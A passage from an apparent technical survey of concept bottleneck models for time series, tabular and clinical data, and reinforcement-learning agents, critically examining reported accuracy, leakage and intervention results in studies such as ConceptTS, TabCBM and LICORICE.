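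De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, argue that models of signals should work with the variables experts use. A doctor understands "onset of tachycardia", the start of an abnormally fast heartbeat, but can make little of "timestep 47". Their main example is an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature for signs of failure. Overheating depends on the current reading, while thermal stress depends on how hot the machine has been and for how long. If the model also predicts future thermal stress, those predictions should change when the engineer corrects the present value. They offer a blueprint for such models, acknowledge that labelling every time step could be expensive, and suggest, among other options, labelling only every few steps.

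Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, describe a circular problem. Defining the meaningful patterns in a signal requires knowing where each one starts and ends, but finding those boundaries requires knowing which patterns to look for. A pattern's importance also depends on what came before it, not just its shape. A flat stretch is unremarkable after a quiet period but may be important after a spike.

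CLIP, which supplied the concept scores for many image models, was trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs (*TimeSenCLIP*, 2025), but signals seldom have captions. The standard forecasting benchmarks contain only numbers (*Teaching Time Series to See and Speak*, 2025). The training set in *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026) has just over 600,000 samples, most of them from collections with no text, so its developers had to generate the captions. Medicine is a partial exception, because researchers can pair physiological signals with clinical notes (*Time Series, Vision, and Language*, 2026). Encoders that connect signals to text exist, but none is as widely used as CLIP is for images.

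### A forecaster with two concepts

Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) avoid the problem in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* by choosing two concepts available for almost any series: a simple forecast and the hour of day. They build these into the Autoformer, a forecasting network that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Its encoder processes past values and their timestamps, and its decoder produces the forecast.

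The simple forecast comes from an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past ones. For electricity, it might add 0.7 times the demand an hour earlier to 0.3 times the demand a day earlier (invented weights). A person can see from the weights how much each past value contributes. Neither concept needs labelling, because the forecast is computed from past values and the hour comes from the timestamps.

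The encoder has three layers, and the middle one is the bottleneck. Van Sprang and colleagues divide it into three components. They train one to resemble the autoregressive model's forecasts and another to resemble the hour of day, and they leave the third without an assigned concept. In one version, the components are attention heads, which compare different stretches of the series in parallel. In the other, they are slices of the output of the layer's feed-forward network, which processes the features further.

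Each component consists of many numbers, none of which has to equal the hour. Training compares the component with the concept using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of examples, CKA calculates how similar each pair is in the component and how similar the same pair is in the concept. It then adjusts the two resulting tables of similarities for their averages and measures how well they agree, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match.

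If two stretches of data start at 3 a.m. and a third starts at 3 p.m., a component with a high CKA score for the hour will have similar numbers for the first two and different numbers for the third. Rotating or rescaling the whole component leaves the score unchanged, so the particular numbers don't matter.

The training loss combines the forecast's mean squared error with the two CKA scores:

L = (1 − α) L_MSE + α L_CKA,

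L_CKA = 1 − ½ (CKA_AR + CKA_hour).

Van Sprang and colleagues set α to 0.3 in their main experiments. On electricity data, the feed-forward version scored 0.61 for the autoregressive forecast and 0.77 for the hour, so L_CKA was 0.31. The attention version scored 0.58 and 0.99, respectively.

A transformer normally has a residual connection around each such block, which adds the block's input to its output. Van Sprang and colleagues remove this connection at the bottleneck because it lets information skip the block. Removing it may lower accuracy, and two general concepts can't cover everything that matters for both road traffic and influenza. The free component lets the network represent other useful information. This component is also a side channel, but the researchers can examine it separately. When they ran the decoder on one component at a time, the autoregressive component gave a smooth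 repeating forecast, the hour component gave a daily cycle, and the free component gave mostly rapid fluctuations.

Some information reaches the output without passing through the bottleneck, because the Autoformer's decoder also receives the timestamps of the forecast period and a copy of the most recent values.

### Accuracy on six benchmarks

The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. Each Autoformer result is an average over five training runs, and both bottleneck versions include the free component.

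| Dataset | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | No bottleneck | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
| Road traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| Influenza-like illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

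The bottleneck's apparent improvements to electricity and traffic forecasts are both doubtful. The electricity error without a bottleneck has a standard deviation of 0.165, about what four runs near 0.2 and one failed run near 0.6 would give. In another set of runs, the error without a bottleneck was 0.202. The traffic error of 0.393 for the feed-forward version is probably a copying mistake, because both the error and its standard deviation match the neighbouring entry in the original table, the attention version's mean absolute error. Without the free component, the feed-forward version's error on traffic was 0.627.

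On the other four datasets, the feed-forward bottleneck raised the error by 1% to 12%, and the attention bottleneck by 5% to 28%. Van Sprang and colleagues describe performance as mostly unaffected, which is fair for the feed-forward version on some datasets.

A bigger problem is that the autoregressive model beat every Autoformer on these four datasets, often by a wide margin. This surprised Van Sprang and colleagues, who suggest that many of the relationships in the data are linear. Someone who wanted an interpretable forecast of exchange rates could use the autoregressive model and read its weights.

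The large network helps most clearly on electricity demand, where the feed-forward bottleneck reached an error of 0.206 even without a free component, less than half the autoregressive model's error. The hour of day alone is unlikely to explain so large an improvement. Either the two components carry much more information than their names suggest, which would be leakage, or the decoder gets the information from its direct inputs. A CKA score of 0.61 is low enough for the components to carry plenty of other information.

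Raising α from 0 to 0.7 left the forecast error on the electricity data between 0.199 and 0.207, which fits this explanation. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that training for interpretability need not make forecasts worse, but the result may also mean that the similarity loss restricts the network very little.

### Correcting a wrong clock

To test interventions, van Sprang and colleagues delayed the input timestamps in the electricity data by up to 23 hours, so the network received the wrong time of day. They also ran the network on the correct timestamps and copied the hour component's values from that run into the run with the delayed timestamps. They left the other two components unchanged.

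In the feed-forward version, this reduced the error for every delay, nearly to its original level. In the attention version, it made forecasts worse when the delay was small, even though that version's hour component had the higher CKA score (0.99 against 0.77). Close resemblance to a concept evidently doesn't guarantee that editing the component will help.

The feed-forward result shows that much of the network's information about the time is in one known place. It has little practical value as a repair, because it requires the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those could give them to the network as input.

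The procedure also shows how far this model is from the 2020 design. Nobody can enter "3 p.m." into the Autoformer's hour component the way a radiologist can set "bone spur" to 1, because CKA, unlike the concept loss, doesn't tie particular values to a meaning. The model has only two concepts, and one is itself a forecast, much like the text concepts that Ludan and colleagues found amounted to doing the task. Its decoder is a neural network that combines the hour, the simple forecast, the free component and its own direct inputs, so no task predictor receives only the concepts.

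### Three other definitions of a concept

Other researchers have tried to define richer concepts for signals. *ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024) uses logical formulas about how a signal behaves over time. In *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026), a language model proposes named conditions. Abeywickrama and colleagues group stretches of a signal by how well a forecaster predicted them.

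| Study | What a concept is | Source of the labels | Main test of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferfoglia and colleagues | A formula with thresholds and time limits | Calculation from the signal | Whether the formulas separate the classes |
| Jiang and colleagues | A named condition, such as calm wind | Rules written by a language model | Replacing the concept scores |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | A cluster of similarly predictable segments | No labels | Deleting segments of the signal |

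None of the three reports a study in which people used the concepts.

### Formulas in temporal logic

Ferfoglia and colleagues write their concepts as formulas in signal temporal logic, a language that engineers already use to specify how machines should behave. A formula combines threshold conditions with "and", "not" and time operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a formula can express that a room will reach 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stay above 22 degrees for an hour.

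Each formula also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. The score is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. For "always", the score is the smallest margin in the interval, and for "eventually", it is the largest. The table shows this for an invented signal with the readings 20, 24 and 27.

| Formula | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
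| Always below 30 | 10, 6, 3 | 3 |
| Eventually above 25 | −5, −1, 2 | 2 |
| Always above 22 | −2, 2, 5 | −2 |

A program can calculate these scores exactly, as it can for a protein's GRAVY, so nobody has to label anything. People don't have to choose the concepts either, because ECATS lists every formula with up to three symbols, fills in many possible thresholds and times, and removes formulas that behave almost identically to others on sample signals. An attention network then relates the signal to the remaining formulas, and a small neural network classifies the signal as normal or anomalous.

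ECATS averaged 96.5% accuracy on 200 signals from a train's cruise control system. Ferfoglia and colleagues don't compare it with an unconstrained model, and the task is easy. They note that a clear-cut condition separates the two classes except for seven outliers. A rule that misclassified only those seven would also score 96.5% (193 out of 200).

The explanations that users see can differ from the formulas in the model. For one anomalous signal, the model selected a formula stating that the value stays at or below 37.3 for the first 24 time units. This is true of every signal in the dataset, so as written it explains nothing. A program therefore lowered the threshold to 28.7 and negated the formula, giving "the value does not always stay at or below 28.7". The change has some basis in the model, because the original formula's robustness is 37.3 minus the signal's highest value in that period,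 which already distinguishes signals with high peaks from signals with low ones. Moving the threshold changes every signal's score by the same amount. But the revised sentence is still a translation, chosen because it separates the classes neatly.

In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) compared a later system from the same group with unconstrained models on ten public datasets, including recordings of gestures, brain activity and heart rhythms. Its mean accuracy was 64%, compared with 79% for the best of the other methods. In detecting ethanol concentration from spectra, it reached 32%, while the best method reached 82%. The average loss of 15 percentage points is large, though they consider it not substantial.

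Readability was measured by counting symbols. On the three datasets tested, explanations of correct predictions averaged between about 4 and 9 symbols after simplification, which is manageable. Formulas that describe a whole class can be much longer. For a dataset that includes simulated epileptic seizures, they averaged 102 symbols, too many for most people to follow.

Even a short formula may not mean much to an expert. One explanation for a gesture was that the second sensor's reading reaches at least 2.156 at some point between time steps 30 and 40. Anyone can check this against the curve, but it doesn't name a hand movement. The formulas describe precisely what a signal does, while De Felice and colleagues ask for variables that engineers also use in their reasoning, such as thermal stress.

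### Rules written by a language model

ConceptTS starts by having a language model name the concepts. Jiang and colleagues used it to forecast PM2.5, the concentration of fine particles in the air, at three monitoring stations in Beijing. They gave the language model a description of the data, summary statistics and profiles of typical periods, and it returned a list of concepts, each with a name, a definition and a short Python rule. The rule for "calm", for instance, checks whether the wind speed stays low. A program then applied the rules to every training example, so the language model didn't have to label any data.

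This method needs no encoder that connects text with signals. The language model turns each phrase into a calculation once, and that calculation can then be run on any number of examples. The labels always agree with the rules, although a rule may be a poor match for its name.

The concepts in ConceptTS cover the past, short blocks of the forecast period, and the forecast period as a whole. One version has 85 concepts. ConceptTS is a concept embedding model whose "present" and "absent" vectors are the same for every input, so a concept's embedding varies only with its predicted probability. This prevents the main form of leakage in ordinary concept embeddings. A side channel carries other information, and a penalty limits its use.

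In the main experiments, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre at one station, compared with 12.34 for XGBoost, the best unconstrained model. ConceptTS seems to lose little accuracy by using named concepts, but this result depends on the side channel, as the next table shows.

| Penalty on the side channel | Error of the full model | Error with the side channel off |
|---|---|---|
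| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The 12.71 figure is for the model with the weakest penalty. With the side channel off, that model did worse than all seven unconstrained models in the comparison. With the strongest penalty, the predictions depended almost entirely on the concepts, and the error was about 25% higher than XGBoost's.

The task was also easier than ordinary forecasting, because the models received measurements of the weather and the other pollutants for the period they had to forecast. One of those pollutants was PM10, which by definition includes PM2.5. When Jiang and colleagues withheld all future measurements, ConceptTS's error rose to 55.59. The best unconstrained model did only slightly better, at about 54.8.

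To find out whether the model uses its concepts, Jiang and colleagues replaced all the predicted probabilities in a version with no side channel.

| Concept values | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 15.4 |
| True labels | 23.3 |
| Random labels | 60.8 |
| Opposite of the true labels | 99.7 |

The large errors in the last two rows show that the forecast depends on the concept scores, but not that the scores mean what their names suggest, since inverting the inputs would increase the error of any model that relied on them.

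The second row is more troubling, because correcting every concept made the forecasts about 50% worse. Jiang and colleagues explain that the probabilities express degrees, such as "slightly cold" and "very cold", and that replacing them with yes-or-no labels removes this information. The knee model that got worse after correction had the same problem. Here the extra information is at least related to the concept, unlike a code for cats and dogs in a "fur" score, but an expert who answered "yes" for "cold" would still make the forecast worse. Letting her enter the temperature might work better.

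Changing one concept at a time gave more sensible results. In two examples, one with clean air and one with heavy pollution, raising the score for "calm" raised the forecast. This fits the physics, since wind disperses particles.

The model distinguished cold periods almost perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), but it did little better than guessing for "the forecast period is warming" (0.60). Concepts about rising, falling or stable values were generally the hardest to learn. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the labels, because summary statistics such as an average slope describe the shape of a curve poorly. For example, a slope can't distinguish a steady rise from a rise followed by a smaller fall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the labels are computed from measurements that the model also receives, so it should be able to learn even a crude rule. The model also recognised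 rising PM2.5 in the past with an AUC of 0.99.

### Concepts from forecasting errors

Abeywickrama and colleagues don't choose any concepts in advance. Their system, ConceptTime, begins by training a forecaster on unlabelled signals. At each time step, the forecaster predicts a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², for the next value. When the actual value, x, arrives, the program calculates how surprising it was:

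s = ½ (log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²).

For signals with several channels, it averages this over the channels. Suppose the forecaster predicts 10 and the actual value is 14. The surprise is 8 if σ is 1, but only about 1.9 if σ is 4, because a larger σ means the forecaster predicted a wider range of likely values.

The program chooses the segment boundaries with the greatest total surprise, within limits on segment length. It then describes each segment by what the forecaster predicted, the pattern of its errors, and when surprise peaked. A clustering method sorts the segments into 8, 16 or 32 groups, and each group is a concept. The program therefore uses the same forecaster for both halves of the circular problem, finding where a pattern starts and identifying what kind of pattern it is.

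A small transformer classifies a new signal using only how strongly each segment belongs to each group. In this respect, ConceptTime is closer to a strict bottleneck than the Autoformer. The next table compares its accuracy with that of the best unconstrained model for each dataset, using either all the class labels or 1% of them.

| Dataset | ConceptTime, all labels | Best unconstrained, all labels | ConceptTime, 1% of labels | Best unconstrained, 1% of labels |
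|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors | 88.9% | 97.3% | 74.6% | 86.6% |
| Epileptic seizures | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Sleep stages | 78.2% | 85.9% | 70.2% | 79.5% |
| Ten mixed datasets (average) | 71.8% | 75.4% | 58.5% | 62.4% |

ConceptTime matched the best model at detecting seizures and beat it when labels were scarce. Abeywickrama and colleagues write that their system overtakes unconstrained models when few labels are available, but it did so only for seizures. On the other three rows, the gap between ConceptTime and the unconstrained models stayed about the same or grew.

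They attribute the system's accuracy to deviations from what the forecaster expected, but their own tests only partly support this. On the phone data, the most useful description of a segment was its average predicted value and variance, which contain no information about errors except their expected size. A good forecaster's average prediction is close to the signal's average level, so these concepts may mostly track how high or low each sensor's readings are. Using other signals from the forecaster to place the segment boundaries changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

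The concepts have numbers instead of names. In the seizure data, group 2 is the most common during seizures and group 7 is the most common at other times. A user can look at typical segments from group 2 and try to work out what they have in common. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that each group's meaning depends on this interpretation. Such concepts are closer to latent features sorted into groups than to named concepts such as "bone spur".

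The lack of names also weakens their claim that the concepts are immune to leakage, because if a concept has no stated meaning, nobody can tell whether its score carries information beyond the concept itself. They reason that the program forms the groups without using the class labels, so the groups can't encode the labels. But Mahinpei's odd-and-even experiment produced leakage in a concept predictor that had never received the output labels.

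The main test of the explanations was to delete segments in order of how closely they matched a group. If accuracy falls quickly, the classifier relied on the deleted segments. This ranking did best on the seizure data and came a close second to a standard attribution method on the phone data. The test shows which parts of the signal the classifier needs, but it doesn't involve changing a concept or asking a person what it means.

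The distance between a segment and its nearest group can also be used to detect when the vocabulary doesn't fit. When Abeywickrama and colleagues added noise to the phone data, this distance distinguished the altered signals from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the amount of noise. The classifier's confidence was close to useless for this. A strict bottleneck would benefit from such a check in any domain, because its concept scores can look just as valid when none of the concepts describes the input.

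The groups did not always mean the same thing when conditions changed. In a test on faulty bearings, a system trained under one set of operating conditions classified recordings from another with 30% to 99% accuracy. Guessing among the three classes would give about 33%. Keeping the groups but retraining the classifier on 5% of the new labels raised average accuracy from 68% to 91%, so the groups were still informative, but their links to fault types had changed.

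## Tables and hospital records: when the inputs already have names

Table columns already have names, such as income in a bank's records or heart rate in a hospital's, so nobody needs a neural network to make these inputs readable. If the columns were the concepts, the concept predictor would have nothing to predict. This happens in the table version of the synthetic data in *Measuring What Matters*, where the model receives the true value of every concept. The same study lists the ten most common datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, and none of them is a table.

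A useful concept therefore has to capture something that no single column records. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) define a concept for tables as a combination of specific values in several columns that a model treats as one unit. Their example is "financial instability", meaning an income between $15,000 and $25,000 and debts above $5,000. When a table records repeated measurements, a concept can also be a summary over time, such as how long a patient's blood pressure stayed low.

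### TabCBM

Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, had already adapted concept activation vectors to tables, as a way to explain finished networks. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *TabCBM*, built the concepts into the network. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises their definition of a concept as a non-linear function of a subset of correlated columns. In simplified form, the score is

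ĉⱼ = gⱼ(mⱼ ⊙ x),

where x is a row of the table, mⱼ is a mask with one weight per column, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Columns with a weight of zero play no part in the concept.

In a hypothetical example, a mask keeps only the weight and height columns. The function gⱼ could then compute body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A person who weighs 90 kg has an index of 27.8 at a height of 1.80 m and 35.2 at 1.60 m. A linear model on the two columns can only approximate this ratio.

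TabCBM can learn with labels for some concepts or none. Without labels, the network groups columns itself, and a person must then work out what each group means.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested TabCBM on real and synthetic tables, including synthetic data modelled on single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. They report that it matched or outperformed state-of-the-art methods, recovered known concepts, and made better predictions when an expert corrected its concepts.

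The synthetic tables are important because their designers know which concepts produced the output. Real tables rarely include this information, and Karolczak and Stefanowski call for more synthetic ones as a counterpart to the bird dataset. But recovering these concepts shows only that a method can find the kind the designers built in. The causes of a loan default or a disease may not divide into neat groups of columns.

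Karolczak and Stefanowski also object that TabCBM's masks show which columns matter but not which values. The mask for weight and height would look the same whether the concept was "obese" or "underweight". The score can still distinguish the two, because gⱼ depends on the values. But the objection is serious for interpretability, because gⱼ is a neural network and the user can read only the mask.

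### Summaries of a patient's first six hours

In *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by building concepts from simple formulas. Their model predicted which intensive care patients would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data covered 15,552 patients from the MIMIC-III database, about 10% of whom received the drugs. The inputs for each patient were 28 vital signs and laboratory values over six hours, plus eight fixed facts such as age.

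The summaries come from Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*. Twelve functions, including the mean, the slope and the time of the first measurement, turn each of the 28 series into 12 numbers, or 336 in all. One function gives the proportion of readings above a threshold φ:

Σₜ wₜmₜ σ((xₜ − φ)/τ) / Σₜ wₜmₜ.

Here xₜ is the reading at hour t, and mₜ is 1 if staff took a reading and 0 if they didn't. The sigmoid function σ replaces a strict count, which usually wouldn't change if the threshold moved slightly, so training would have no signal about which way to move it. The constant τ sets how sharp the step is, and Wu and colleagues use 0.1. The weight wₜ is close to 1 for recent hours and close to 0 for earlier ones, and training also determines how far back the weight stays close to 1.

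The next table shows the formula applied to an invented series, with a threshold of 1.0 and all hours counted equally. The readings are in standard deviations from the average.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | none | 1.3 |
| Counts as | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.98 | – | 0.95 |

The five values average 0.53, while a strict count would give three out of five, or 0.60.

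Johnson and colleagues fed such summaries to logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. A doctor can understand each summary, but not a list of several hundred. Wu and colleagues therefore add a bottleneck layer of a few concepts, each with its own list of weights βₖ on the summaries and the original inputs. No one labels these concepts. Training minimises

L_y + λ₁ Σₖ ‖βₖ‖₁ + λ₂ Σₖ Σ_{j≠k} |cos(βⱼ, βₖ)|,

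where L_y is the prediction loss, weighted so that the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. The λ₁ term pushes most weights to zero. The λ₂ term penalises two concepts for using the same inputs in similar proportions.

After training, a search shortens the lists further. It starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds whichever pairing of an input and a concept raises the AUC most. It stops when there are ten times as many pairings as concepts, so a model with four concepts has at most 40 pairings, divided among the concepts in any way. Wu and colleagues settled on four concepts because more barely improved the predictions. When they ran the search on a model with eight concepts, the first 15 inputs it chose all belonged to four of the eight.

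### Predictions and one doctor's opinion

The bottleneck model predicted about as well as logistic regression when both used the search. The search improved both models compared with keeping the inputs with the largest weights, and it helped most when the lists were short. So most of the benefit of short lists is available without a bottleneck.

Without the penalties, the bottleneck model beat logistic regression and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Wu and colleagues don't use this version for explanations, because its concepts may not mean anything. They attribute its advantage over logistic regression to the extra layer, but an extra linear layer cannot make a linear model more flexible. Either the network has a non-linear step that the paper doesn't describe, or the advantage comes from training.

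An intensive care specialist looked at the concepts of two models with similar accuracy. In one, the groups made sense:

| Main inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Urine output, mean arterial pressure, blood urea | Kidney function |
| Lactate, oxygen in the blood | Sepsis |
| Consciousness, heart rate, breathing rate | Severity of illness |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Breathing |

The last group has only one input. Wu and colleagues consider this too sparse, because the concept is then just that input. In the other model, two groups resembled those in the table and two were puzzling. One of the puzzling groups combined breathing rate with a measure of blood clotting.

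We would expect this if both steps are linear, because the two layers are then equivalent to one, as they are in image classifiers. Suppose low urine output adds 0.8 to a patient's predicted risk, low blood pressure 0.7 and high lactate 0.5. One model might group urine output with blood pressure, giving subtotals of 1.5 and 0.5. Another might group blood pressure with lactate, giving 0.8 and 1.2. Both add up to 2.0, so we can't choose between the groupings by comparing the models' accuracy.

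Wu and colleagues also moved single inputs from one concept to another in a small model, which lowered its AUC from 0.721 to between 0.585 and 0.635. They take this as evidence that the concept definitions are faithful to the prediction. But moving an input also changes how strongly it affects the output, and may reverse its effect, so the AUC could drop in the same way even if the original grouping were meaningless.

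*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) addresses the ambiguity by offering experts a choice of concept sets. On a synthetic dataset that more than seven meaningfully different sets of concepts can explain, the method found six, while a naive method found one. Offering a choice helps only if one of the proposed sets makes sense to the expert.

### Decision-tree leaves as concepts

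*Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small decision tree once, freezes it, and uses its leaves as concepts. The tree sorts patients by a series of threshold questions, and each leaf, or endpoint, corresponds to a rule such as "over 60, with high cholesterol and chest pain". A neural network learns to predict each patient's leaf, and a linear layer predicts the outcome from the leaf probabilities. Freezing the tree is meant to keep the meanings of the concepts fixed while the rest of the model adapts to new patients.

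Cho and colleagues trained models on one group of patients after another, divided by age or year of admission, and tested whether the models still worked on the earlier groups. In the main comparison, their model could store some old examples and train on them again. The table shows performance on earlier groups with and without the stored examples, alongside XGBoost's, which combines many small decision trees. The scores are AUCs except for diabetes, where they are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

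| Dataset | Tree of Concepts, storing examples | XGBoost, storing examples | Tree of Concepts, not storing | XGBoost, not storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Intensive care, by year | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With stored examples, Tree of Concepts did slightly better than XGBoost, although most of the gaps are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. Without stored examples, it forgot more than XGBoost. The fixed concepts seem to help somewhat, since replacing the tree for each new group lowered the heart disease score from 0.80 to 0.73.

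It is harder to tell how much the predictions depend on the rules. The heart disease data have only 180 training patients, and the listed settings require at least 50 in each leaf, so the tree can have at most three leaves. A model that used only a patient's leaf could therefore give at most three different risk estimates. Yet when trained on all the groups together, Tree of Concepts reached an AUC of 0.89, the same as XGBoost and well above the 0.83 of an ordinary decision tree. The likely explanation is leakage through the leaf probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1. However, Cho and colleagues report that using the tree's own leaf assignments changes performance little, which is hard to reconcile with this gap unless their comparison tree was poor.

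The network's most probable leaf matched the patient's actual leaf in 81% to 91% of cases. A program can find the correct leaf every time by checking a few numbers in the table, so here the concept predictor adds errors to something already known. The same accuracy might be respectable for a bird photograph. Cho and colleagues argue that a learned predictor works better when the population changes. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether clinicians find the explanations easier to understand.

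### What a bottleneck adds to a readable model

On images, where the accurate models are opaque, a concept bottleneck model makes the last step readable. For tables, there have long been accurate alternatives to neural networks. Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025) write in *TabSTAR* that ensembles of decision trees still dominate prediction from tables, although large pretrained networks are starting to compete. An XGBoost ensemble of hundreds of trees is no easier to read than a neural network, but a sparse linear model or a single small tree is readable all the way from input to output.

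Grouping inputs can shorten a long explanation, but a linear model doesn't need a bottleneck for this. Its inputs' contributions add up, so a hospital's doctors could choose to group urine output and blood urea under "kidneys" and show their exact subtotal. *CAT* (2024) similarly groups columns into broader concepts, but uses a more flexible additive model.

A stronger case for learned concepts is that they can capture interactions, as in the body mass index example. A decision tree also captures interactions, but it places each patient in exactly one leaf. Someone with both kidney trouble and an infection needs a leaf for that combination, whereas a bottleneck layer can give both concepts high scores. This advantage requires a non-linear concept function, which is harder to interpret than a linear one.

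Interventions are also less useful. A radiologist can correct a bone-spur score because she sees something in the x-ray that the model missed. When a formula computes a concept from a table, there are no such mistakes to correct. If a blood pressure entry is wrong, the doctor can correct the entry itself, which works with any model.

Correcting a concept helps when the doctor knows something that the table doesn't contain. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) illustrates how such information can help diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. It uses a language model to extract concepts from clinical notes and adds them to the table's columns.

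| Model | Accuracy, columns only | Accuracy, columns and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 78% |
| Decision tree | 64% | 73% |
| Neural network | 69% | 79% |

All three models improved by 9 to 12 percentage points, and logistic regression with the concepts beat the neural network without them. The concepts helped because they added new information, which a simple model could use just as well as a complex one. Some of that information may be the doctors' suspicions, since doctors wrote the notes while treating the patient.

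### Naming a concept afterwards

TabCBM's unlabelled concepts and those of Wu and colleagues, unlike the knee model's, are named after they are learned, if at all. Some newer systems automate the naming. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, use a sparse autoencoder to split a network's latent features into simpler units and assign each unit a human-readable meaning. They report better predictions than interpretable models and about the same performance as opaque ones. *InterpreTabNet* uses GPT-4 to describe its learned column masks in words.

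A group of columns with known weights is more informative than an anonymous unit, because a doctor can see what went into it. But an unnamed group is not yet a concept in the original sense, because it has no correct value apart from the one the model computes. Whether a knee has a bone spur doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so one can measure how often the model is right. For an unnamed group, as for ConceptTime's numbered groups, concept accuracy and leakage are undefined, and a person who wants to correct the score has nothing to compare it with.

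The unit was never trained to match the name it is given. The group that the specialist linked to kidney function includes mean arterial pressure, and vasopressors treat low blood pressure. The group may therefore predict the need for these drugs partly because it measures blood pressure directly. A doctor who set the score to "normal" because she knew a patient's kidneys were healthy would also erase the evidence that the patient's blood pressure was falling.

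Wu and colleagues leave open whether clinicians should define and label the concepts before training or change them when using the model. Labelling them first would give "kidney function" a checkable meaning, but learning the concepts automatically was meant to avoid that work.

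## Agents that act: game players and a self-driving car

The hospital models learned from records that existed before training, but a game-playing agent produces its own training examples as it plays, and these change as it improves. If an expert labels the concepts in its early games, the labels may cover situations that the finished agent rarely meets.

Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the screen of a video game, and takes an action, such as moving a paddle up. The environment then changes to a new state and may give a reward, such as a point. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

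r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, and a reward may depend on a choice it made hundreds of steps earlier.

### From state to concepts to action

A concept-based policy has the same two parts as the knee model, but its input is a state s and its output is a probability for each action:

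π(s) = f(g(s)).

In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues trained policies like this for groups of agents by adding the concept error to the usual training objective:

L = L_RL + λL_C.

This is joint training, where L_C is the concept loss and L_RL is the loss from the chosen reinforcement learning method. It requires a concept label for every state the agent encounters during training, which can mean millions of labels.

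Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, tried to use only a few hundred or a few thousand labels. An untrained agent sees only a small part of the game, so the simplest way to save labels, collecting them all at the start, would miss the rest. In DoorKey, one of their test environments, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. An agent that moves at random seldom gets through the door, so the concept predictor would learn little about open doors from that agent's states.

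LICORICE therefore spreads the labels over two to five rounds. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy and collects unlabelled states. LICORICE chooses some of these for an expert to label and trains g on all the labels collected so far. It then freezes g and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy reaches new states, from which LICORICE chooses in the next round.

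Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste the expert's time. The program keeps each state with a probability of only 2% or 10%, depending on the game. It then trains five separate concept predictors and asks for labels where they disagree most. For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement is

1 − (share of predictors that chose the most popular value).

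If three of the five predictors classify the door as closed and two classify it as open, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0.

### Rewards with few labels

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE in five environments. In PixelCartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. DoorKey and DynamicObstacles take place on small grids, and Boxing and Pong are Atari games. The concepts are mostly positions, directions and speeds, such as the key's column or the ball's velocity.

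The table gives rewards as a percentage of what an agent earned when it trained on the true concept values. The "best rival" is the best of three simpler ways of using the same number of labels. The joint model had unlimited labels and used between 1 million and 15 million.

| Environment | Concepts | Labelled states | LICORICE | Best rival | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 100% | 36% | 100% |
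| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 99% | 89% | 100% |
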